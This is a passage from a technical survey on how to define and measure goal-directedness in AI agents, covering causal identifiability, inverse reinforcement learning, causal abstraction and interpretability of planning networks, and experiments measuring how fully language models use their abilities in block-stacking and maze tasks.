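Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose two gauges on a machine always move together because one controls the other. To reach any desired pair of readings, an agent only needs to predict how the readings will respond to its actions. If someone disconnects one of the gauges or locks its reading, the agent also needs to know which gauge controls the other. This supports the adaptation definition's emphasis on changes to the environment, at least when the aim is to find out whether a system understands what its actions cause.

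### Finding the goal when the environment is known

Both theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the observer of the greenhouse doesn't know how much the gardener cares about frost, the switch at $q = 5/12$ has more than one explanation. The gardener may think frost has probability 0.6 and causes a loss of 4 units, or probability 0.3 and a loss of 8. The observer could distinguish these by announcing a lottery between certain frost and no frost. The gardener would switch at $q = 1/4$ in the first case and at $q = 1/8$ in the second, whatever the gardener thinks about heaters. This works only if the gardener believes the announced odds.

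Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use lotteries of this kind to find an unknown reward function. They assume that the agent knows its environment and behaves optimally in it, and that the experimenter can decide what every action leads to. The procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states and let the preferred states compete again, until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
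2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Vary the odds until the agent is indifferent.

For example, suppose a mouse likes cheese best and an empty dish least. It prefers a sugar cube to a 60% chance of cheese, but prefers an 80% chance of cheese to the sugar cube. If cheese is worth 1 and an empty dish 0, the sugar cube must be worth between 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter can then try a 70% chance and keep halving the range. Since one environment can contain many such choices, about 20 environments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01.

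Some uncertainty about an agent's reward always remains. Nobody can identify the units in which an agent measures reward, but the units don't affect its behaviour. A more serious problem is that an agent that doesn't care about anything might happen to behave exactly as if it wanted cheese. Amin and Singh therefore guarantee finding the right reward only for agents that have some preference.

Real experimenters can rarely choose what every action leads to, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like square $y$ and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the route. Adding walls can show which is true. In their example, the agent goes to $y$ when that takes at most 4 steps and reaching $x$ would take at least 11, which shows that it values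 both squares and how the two values compare.

Amin and Singh tested how well an agent's reward function can be inferred from its behaviour in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze to observe, the best method they tried still got at least one square's value wrong by more than 5 on average. When they used several mazes, they chose each new one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one.

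The 2026 maze study of GPT-OSS-20B notes that this approach assumes an agent that sees everything, always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and an experimenter who can redesign the agent's world. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. If such an agent misunderstands a new maze, an observer who assumes that it understands will attribute its behaviour to its goal instead of to a false belief.

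### What familiar behaviour leaves undetermined

Often nobody can test a system in the environments that matter most. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They make the generous assumptions that the AI knows exactly what each decision leads to in the familiar environment and always maximises its expected utility, which the observer can measure.

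In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures half of these patients and treatment B cures all. Among the other patients, each treatment cures a third. Overall, A cures 40% and B cures 60%, so the AI chooses B. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

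It might seem obvious that the AI will still choose B. But the patients whose blood pressure is good only because of the drug may respond differently from those whose blood pressure was good anyway. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything the AI has seen:

| | Cured by treatment A | Cured by treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
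| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second. Its behaviour so far is the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell which model it believes, even though they know exactly what it wants.

Sometimes an observer can still rule out a decision. When the AI learns nothing else about a patient before it chooses, the condition in this example becomes

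$$P_B(\text{good, cured}) - P_A(\text{good, cured}) > 1 - P(\text{good})$$

where "good" means naturally good blood pressure and the subscripts show the treatment. The left-hand side is B's known advantage, and the right-hand side is the share of patients whose response to the drug is unknown. In the familiar environment, these are 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had naturally good blood pressure and the cure rates among them stayed the same, they would be 0.45 and 0.1. Even if every remaining patient did better with A, B would be the better choice, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

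Observing the AI in more environments narrows down the decisions it might make. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, without learning what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes it treats patients fairly, because any behaviour is compatible with that belief. Fairly here means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

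The predictions get weaker still if the AI has learned a substitute goal, as the CoinRun network did. Suppose the AI has its own standard of health, and a patient whose medical test shows they are healthy has at least a 90% chance of meeting it. In the original example, the AI might have believed A to be better than B by up to 40 percentage points. That upper limit now rises to 64 points, or to 100 if there is no known link between the two standards of health.

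These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the observer in it has seen the agent deal well with every change in a very large set. Someone who has seen the agent in only a few environments cannot use the theorem to predict how it will behave in others, or be sure that it will do well in them.

### MEG across several environments

MacDermott and colleagues give no formula for extending MEG to changed environments, and it is unclear whether anyone has computed such a measure since. The 2026 maze study changes the environment but compares the model's moves with the best possible moves instead of calculating MEG.

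One possible version would require a single utility function and a single level of competence $\beta$ to predict behaviour in all $K$ environments:

$$\max_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\log \pi_\beta^{(k)}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is what the system does in environment $k$ after a chance to adapt, and $\pi_\beta^{(k)}$ is the behaviour predicted from the goal in that environment. We can try this on three mice and two kinds of floor, with the cheese placed at random. The usual floor moves a mouse in the direction it walks, and the reversed floor moves it in the opposite direction.

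| Mouse | Usual floor alone | Reversed floor alone | Both floors, one $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always walks towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Learns which way to walk | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Calculating MEG separately for each floor doesn't distinguish the last two mice, because the habitual mouse's reliable failure on the reversed floor scores as high as success. When the floors are scored together, the habitual mouse gets zero, because no single $\beta$ can describe a mouse that always seeks the cheese on one floor and always avoids it on the other. This matches the result of the adaptation test.

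The combined score would also penalise a mouse for being clumsy in unfamiliar places. A mouse that makes no mistakes on the usual floor but is right only 80% of the time on the reversed one would score 0.37, although its separate scores average 0.44. Giving each environment its own $\beta$ of zero or more would allow for this clumsiness but still exclude the habitual mouse's change from success to failure.

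Either version would depend on which environments the experimenter included. If the cheese were on the right in nine environments out of ten, the mouse that always goes right would score 0.37 towards cheese with a single $\beta$, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese but goes the wrong way one time in ten.

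## Looking for decisions and goals inside a neural network

Researchers can test how a system responds to changes in its environment without looking inside it. With a neural network, they can also read every number inside, change any of them and run the network again. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies. But it is hard to know which of the billions of numbers to call a decision, a belief or a goal.

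Suppose a network steers a mouse through a maze. The decision is easy to find, because it is the network's output. A belief would be an internal variable for something like the position of the cheese. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require that such a variable carry information about the cheese, that the network use that information, and that the variable be able to misrepresent where the cheese is. A goal would be a variable that, when changed, sends the mouse somewhere else without altering its beliefs about the maze or its skill at getting around.

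### What could serve as a variable

Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Its output is called its activation, and in many networks this is zero if the sum is negative. In a mechanised graph, activations are events and weights are part of the rules that determine them. Kenton and colleagues require that a modeller can measure each variable and set it independently of the others, and the candidate variables inside a network differ in how well they meet these requirements.

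A researcher can read and set every weight in a network, but a single weight means little. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If a network's goal is in its weights, it is in a pattern across many of them.

Researchers can easily read and set a neural network's activations. But some combinations of activations never occur for any input, and if a researcher forces one on the network, the response is hard to interpret. Networks also tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons and use the same neuron for several purposes.

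Learned features are patterns of activation in a neural network that are identified by a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. These patterns often overlap. If two of them are 60 degrees apart, adding one unit of the first also raises the measured value of the second by half a unit, so a researcher can measure both but cannot set one without changing the other.

Perpendicular directions in activation space avoid this problem. The activations in a layer are the coordinates of a point, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Moving the point along one direction doesn't change its position along any perpendicular direction. However, there are infinitely many sets of perpendicular directions, and most of them don't correspond to anything meaningful.

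### Swapping activations in a toy network

Researchers can test such choices with causal abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues used to relate groups to their members. Here, it relates a detailed model, the network, to a simpler one, an algorithm that a researcher suspects the network implements.

In the standard example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, and then checks whether they are equal.

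Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for this task, simplified from one in *Causal Abstraction*. If each object $x_i$ is 0 or 1, the first layer of neurons computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be positive. Their sum $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

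$$y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

The network answers "yes" if $y$ is 0. When exactly one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together play the part of $B_1$. An interchange intervention tests it as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 0, 0, 0, 1. The first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. The first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is again "no".
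3. Run the base input again, but replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the source. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so $p$ and $q$ are both 1, $y$ is 0 and the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by setting $B_1$ to its source value, "no match". $B_2$ is also "no match" in the base input, so the algorithm answers "yes" too.

The agreement is informative because neither input produces a "yes" by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the network and algorithm agree on all of them. If the researcher had matched $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone, the network and algorithm would agree on only 176 pairs, or 69%, because $h_1$ does not register a mismatch when $x_2$ is the larger number.

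To look for a goal in the same way, a researcher would need to give the algorithm a variable for what the mouse seeks. The mouse could go for water in the source run and for cheese in the base run. If the researcher copies the right activations from the source run into the base run, the mouse should head for the water in the base maze, by a route that suits that maze.

A swap of this kind affects a single run and does not change the weights, so it is an object-level intervention. A perfect score therefore shows how a network makes its choices, but not whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects. For the frozen network that plays two slot machines, a researcher could swap the part of memory that records the last payoff and see whether the next choice changed as the table predicts. If it did, this would show that the stored payoff controls the choice. Testing for adaptation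 would still require changing the machines' actual payoffs.

### Learning where a variable is

A trained network rarely keeps its variables in separate neurons, as the toy network does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show what happens otherwise with a network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons store the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34) and the input (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). The network outputs 1 if

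$$1.28\,y_1 + 0.60\,y_2 = 2$$

If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), copying the source's second input into the base should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. But swapping the second neuron's value makes the left-hand side 1.77, and swapping the first neuron's value makes it 0.23. To get the intended result, the researcher has to rotate both points back by 20 degrees, swap the second coordinate, and rotate the result forward again. This gives (1.28, 0.60), and the left-hand side is 2.

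In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. A method called distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the algorithm.
2. Choose a base and a source input, and work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate the network's activations, swap the assigned coordinates, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
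4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the matching-pairs task and could not find the algorithm's variables in any group of neurons. The algorithm did fit the network after they applied a learned rotation to one layer.

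*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without any indication of where in the detailed model each high-level variable is. The rotation matters because a researcher who wants to find a network's goal, and perhaps monitor or change it, also needs to know where it is.

### When every network fits every algorithm

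A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map must be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the test tells us almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, for interventions of the interchange type, if five conditions hold:

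- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an unlimited map can recover the exact input from the activations. The third means that it can always find activations that make the rest of the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore act like a lookup table and compute the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues say their proof exploits an extreme form of overfitting.

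They also tried to learn such maps in practice. On the matching-pairs task, they used networks with three layers of neurons that were almost always right. With rotations, the algorithm fitted much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network did its computation. That pattern disappeared when they used a flexible non-linear map, because the algorithm then fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

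The language-model results were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, small language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, on a sentence-completion task. For example, if Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi then gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task, yet a non-linear map matched all four to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy before training, when their weights were random. The 410-million-weight model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, so the quality of the fit did not show when the model had learned the task.

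The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't meet its last condition. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. Another algorithm, which only copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% with every map that Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because the maps were too small.

McGregor and colleagues' theorem about policies raised the same problem for behaviour. A perfect fit is not evidence if the observer can choose any goal or any map.

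### Limiting the maps

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Much research assumes that networks store concepts along directions, and in the language-model experiment the fit of linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. There is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which a linear map would miss.

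Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose the mouse's network has two neurons. The first, $u$, is 1 if the maze has white walls and −1 if they are grey, and no later part of the network uses it. The second, $v$, is 1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and the mouse goes right when $v$ is positive. In all the test mazes, white walls happen to go with cheese on the right.

A researcher suspects that the mouse chooses by the colour of the walls, and uses the new coordinates

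$$z_1 = u, \qquad z_2 = v - u$$

In the test mazes, $z_2$ is always 0. If the researcher copies $z_1$ from a white maze into a run in a grey one, translating back gives $v = z_2 + z_1 = 1$, and the mouse goes right. The opposite swap makes it go left. The wall-colour algorithm scores 100%, although the network uses no information about the walls.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call this kind of result a parasite feature, which connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever a layer has one direction of each kind and the inputs are separated clearly enough. They also prove that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

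Sutter and colleagues' most worrying example is one that researchers had considered plausible. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. It might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, taking "no carry" from 18 + 11 and inserting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues could not find such a variable by only rotating the model's activations, but they did find one with a map that could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. When they deleted those two dimensions from the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. They could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

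The deletion is not conclusive by itself, because networks can sometimes make up for a deleted part, but the geometry supports the same conclusion. When the researchers mapped whether a subject is singular or plural, a feature the model was known to use, inputs lay in the region that produced the matching verb. For the carry feature, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

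### Requiring maps to predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map between them is contorted, because the map lets a researcher control the network in exactly the way the algorithm predicts. They compare the result of Sutter, Minder and colleagues with theorems such as Richens and Everitt's, which show that a capable agent must have a causal model in some sense but don't show how the model is stored. But they argue that a *good* explanation should fit known cases and also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

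If someone solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the two pairs, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A map that works like a lookup table has no entry for arrows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found this limitation in their own experiment, where their non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy when the test sentences contained only names absent from training.

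The wall-colour hypothesis fails in the same way. In a white maze with cheese on the left, $v$ is −1 and the mouse goes left, but the algorithm predicts it will go right. The researcher would have to think of testing such a maze, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to discover what their network was pursuing. Researchers who look inside a network therefore still need varied environments, but they can also run extra checks, such as deleting $u$ and finding that the mouse behaves as before.

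### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The most detailed searches for plans inside game-playing networks use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. Its training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a model of the game's rules or a procedure for searching ahead.

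The network has three layers with the same layout as the board, so in every layer each square has its own set of 32 activations. Before each move, it goes through three rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues guessed that it might plan with two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever will;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever will.

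Both concepts are about the future, so the researchers had to let the network finish the level to find the right answers. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a weighted sum of activations. A probe that read only the activations for one square needed just 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations helped very little, so the network appears to store its plan for each square in that square's activations.

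Together, the predicted directions form paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw several paths grow at once during the rounds of computation, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the network first extended a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe shows that activations carry information but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations that represented the plan, and could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. They changed the activations rather than the board, so the results show that the stored plan influences the moves.

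Steering could work through an accidental pathway, as it did with the carry feature, but other evidence makes this less likely here. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute, as expected if it used that time to improve its plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the weights of another Sokoban network produce such plans. The network stores future moves in particular sets of activations, called path channels. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a blocked path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets another path replace it.

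These findings give a fairly clear idea of where the parts of an agent might be in such a network. The path channels hold its plan, and the weights between them hold part of its knowledge of what its actions do. That knowledge is fixed once training ends. If boxes then began to move the opposite way when pushed, the network would presumably keep extending its paths by the old rule, like the mouse that keeps walking towards the cheese on a reversed floor.

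The goal is harder to locate than the plan. Changing the plan changes the means, and this could also steer a network that had no goal and always followed its stored path. A more direct test would be to make the network represent a target on an empty square, without altering its plan, and see whether it worked out a route there. If it did so from many positions and around new obstacles, the representation of targets would be functioning as a goal.

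### Scoring a network against its own hidden states

MacDermott and colleagues propose another way to connect goals with a network's interior. They would use MEG, their measure of goal-directedness, to score behaviour against utility functions defined on the network's hidden states (the activations between its input and output). Researchers would then not have to guess which features of the world the network's goals involve, because the candidates would come from distinctions the network makes.

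Suppose each run has one yellow object, placed at random on the left or the right. Half the time it is cheese and half the time a sponge, and the mouse always goes to it. If we score the mouse for the goal of getting cheese, the best model predicts every move in the runs with cheese but does no better than chance in the runs with a sponge, so the MEG is 0.35, half the maximum. Now suppose one of the network's neurons is active whenever the mouse has something yellow in front of it. If we use that neuron's activation after the move as the utility function, the model predicts every move and the MEG is 0.69. The higher score suggests that the mouse's goal is to reach yellow things, even if no researcher had considered colour.

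For a network without memory, a score of this kind cannot exceed the best score for a goal in the outside world. The network's hidden state after a move depends on the move only through the new state of the world, so MacDermott and colleagues' result about intermediate variables applies. In the example, the goal of reaching something yellow also scores 0.69. Using hidden states has the advantage of narrowing the search.

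A network with memory is harder to assess because its later hidden states may record what it saw and what it then did. A flexible enough utility function could then reward the network for having done whatever it always does, just as one could say that a lectern has the goal of staying where it is. One can restrict the utility function to weighted sums of activations, or to neurons that respond to the latest input, but the result then depends on that restriction, much as the test for an algorithm depends on which alignment maps are allowed.

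This is still a behavioural measure, even though it is built from the network's internals, because the utility function also has to predict behaviour. A neuron that is active near cheese could score highly without influencing the mouse's choices. To test whether it does influence them, a researcher would have to change what the neuron responds to, give the network a chance to adapt if it can, and see whether the network starts to seek something else. Some recent work combines behavioural and internal evidence differently. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a model's moves with the map of the maze decoded from its activations.

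## Measuring goal-directedness in large language models

The adaptation test and MEG are easy to apply to a mouse with two choices, but applying either in full to a large language model would take far more experiments than anyone could run, so researchers test one part of the definitions at a time or measure something related.

### The cost of a complete search

The procedure of Kenton and colleagues tests each pair of variables under every setting of the others. For the mouse on the ice, we can count these settings. The mouse's choice, position and meal have two values each, so there are 8 combinations of events. Suppose also that every mechanism is a deterministic rule. The rule for the mouse's choice is either "left" or "right", because the choice has no parents. The rule for its position can copy the choice, reverse it, or ignore it and always give one side or the other. The meal depends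 on the position in one of four similar ways. Altogether, there are

$$2^3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 256$$

joint settings. If the rules could instead use any probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there would be about 1.3 million.

The number grows very quickly with more variables. If a two-valued variable has two such parents, its rule must give an answer in four situations, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Twenty variables of this kind have

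$$2^{20} \times 16^{20} = 2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

joint settings. (In a graph without loops, the first two variables can't have two parents, which lowers the total to $2^{95}$.) At a billion settings per second, even the lower number would take more than a trillion years. A real experiment would be much slower, because the system needs time to learn after each change of mechanism.

Extra assumptions reduce the number of combinations we need to test. If we assume that single events don't affect the mouse's policy, we can find out what the policy responds to by varying only the rules for its position and its meal, which takes 16 combinations instead of 128. With twenty variables, however, each policy could still respond to $2^{76}$ combinations of the other rules.

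Merging the twenty variables into five of the same kind saves more work, leaving $2^{25}$ settings, or about 34 million. But merging variables can create or hide agents. Jørgensen and colleagues' abstraction condition can be used to test whether the coarser model is accurate, but the test requires interventions on the detailed model. Merging therefore saves work only if the modeller already has good reason to trust the result.

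Another option is to test a random sample of settings. If a policy responds to some change in 5% of settings, 59 random tests have a 95% chance of finding a response, however many variables there are. If it responds in one setting in a million, the experimenter needs about three million tests for the same chance. Sampling is less reliable for the action cut, which requires the response to disappear in every setting where the action has no effects. A sample can miss settings where the response persists, and the procedure would then wrongly label a variable as a decision.

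Someone who already suspects a particular goal can skip most of the search and make a few chosen changes, as most of the language-model experiments below do. For example, to test whether a mouse moves to get cheese, we can move the cheese, then move it again when stepping has no effect on where the mouse ends up.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the adaptation definition, does not think it matters much how hard the definition is to apply. He told a reader who asked about this that the main value of the work is to clarify concepts. In his view, influence, incentives and agency all build on causality, and a causal model makes the assumptions of an informal argument explicit. He at first called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant", then said he had worded this slightly too strongly. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular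 language model is an agent.

MEG needs no such search, because the modeller chooses the decision and the suspected goal. But someone has to run policies other than the system's own and measure how well they do. This is easy in a simulated grid, but a chat assistant's environment includes its users, who would have to talk to many versions of the assistant that choose words partly at random. There are also far too many policies to consider, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different replies of 100 tokens. Sorting replies into a few types, such as "agrees" and "disagrees", would make the calculation possible, but the score would depend on which types the modeller chose. The modeller must also choose a goal outside the conversation, since almost any model scores highly if the goal is to produce the text it already produces.

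### Making a model aware of a change

An experimenter can give a language model the chance to learn about a change, which the adaptation test requires, by retraining it, letting it discover the change, or describing the change in the prompt.

Retraining requires a new training run for every change, and it tests the training process rather than the finished network. If the model has to discover the change itself, it may fail because it explores badly, even if it would have pursued the goal when told about the change. Describing the change to the model takes little compute, but the model has to treat the description as true and infer its consequences.

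Singh and colleagues compare two of these methods. They use three versions of each terminal job. $P_{\text{base}}$ is the success rate in the original environment, $P_{\text{novel}}$ the rate after an unannounced change, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ the rate when the instructions describe the change. The share of the loss that the description recovers is

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

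This share ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models, so none of them recovered the whole loss.

A useful fourth version would include a false announcement of a change. If a model then abandoned a method that still worked, even after receiving evidence that it worked, it would be responding to the announcement rather than to the effects of its actions.

### Performance compared with ability

Language models may also fail because they lack some ability that the task requires. MEG does not distinguish a model that can't do something from one that doesn't try, because its score for a known goal depends only on how well the system does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. For a given task, their measure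 compares three average scores:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average random actions would get, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average a system with the same abilities could reach. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance.

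Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and random pairs average 16 cm. If the model's measuring skill would let it average 17.8 cm but it actually averages 17 cm, its goal-directedness is $1/1.8 = 0.56$.

In the experiments, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. To find out what its measuring skill would allow, Everitt and colleagues used a simulation:

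1. Give the model the sole task of estimating one block's height, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from a real tower task and add one of these errors to each true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and note the true height of their tower.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

They used four tasks with three to five blocks:

- **Information gathering**: build the tallest two-block tower.
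- **Cognitive effort**: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute**: actually build the two equal towers, in an environment that replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
- **Combined**: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

For the last three, they also measured how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it worked out their heights, how well it picked the best one and, where it had to build, how well it could build a given arrangement.

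They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all now several generations old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both scored very highly on plan and execute, although neither did the task perfectly. On the information-gathering and combined tasks, even these two seemed to score somewhat below 1, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Most models clearly failed to use their full abilities on some tasks.

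The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build something than when its whole task was to estimate a height. The greater length of the full task did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it did not, and it built a worse tower than it could have.

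The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also ranked similarly in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait of a model, at least in block-stacking tasks.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether prompts could change a model's goal-directedness by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information-gathering task, or that its answer didn't matter. The first message improved its performance and the second worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed. This is surprising for a model that came close to a full score on the same task, unless most of its shortfall was with five blocks.

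The measure assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If a model measured carelessly in both settings, it would seem to lack the ability, and the measure would overstate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that took too many steps, which may have inflated the smaller models' scores. A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because developers may have trained it to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block many times.

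Unlike the formal definitions, this experiment measures only how well a model pursues a stated goal in one kind of environment. It never changes the effects of the model's actions, so a model with a thorough but fixed habit could score 1.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a model's behaviour with what its activations reveal about its beliefs. GPT-OSS-20B received a maze as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The share of the model's moves that followed a shortest route fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest.

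The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not relying on something like a habit of heading right. But "left" still moved the model left in every version, so in terms of the formal definitions, this tests whether a policy corrects for what it observes, not whether it adapts when its actions have new effects.

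However, a useless key did influence the model's choice of route. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained classifiers on its activations from just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a square, each classifier predicted whether the square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. In 11 by 11 mazes, a small neural network classified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear classifier got only 39.1% right. The decoded maps were blurred. The most likely position for the model or the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even in the largest mazes, but the walls were much less clear.

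If the model's own map is wrong, a move that looks like a mistake may be sensible given what the model believes. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on both the real and the decoded maps:

| Wall density | Moves that were best on the real map | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | none made |
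| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
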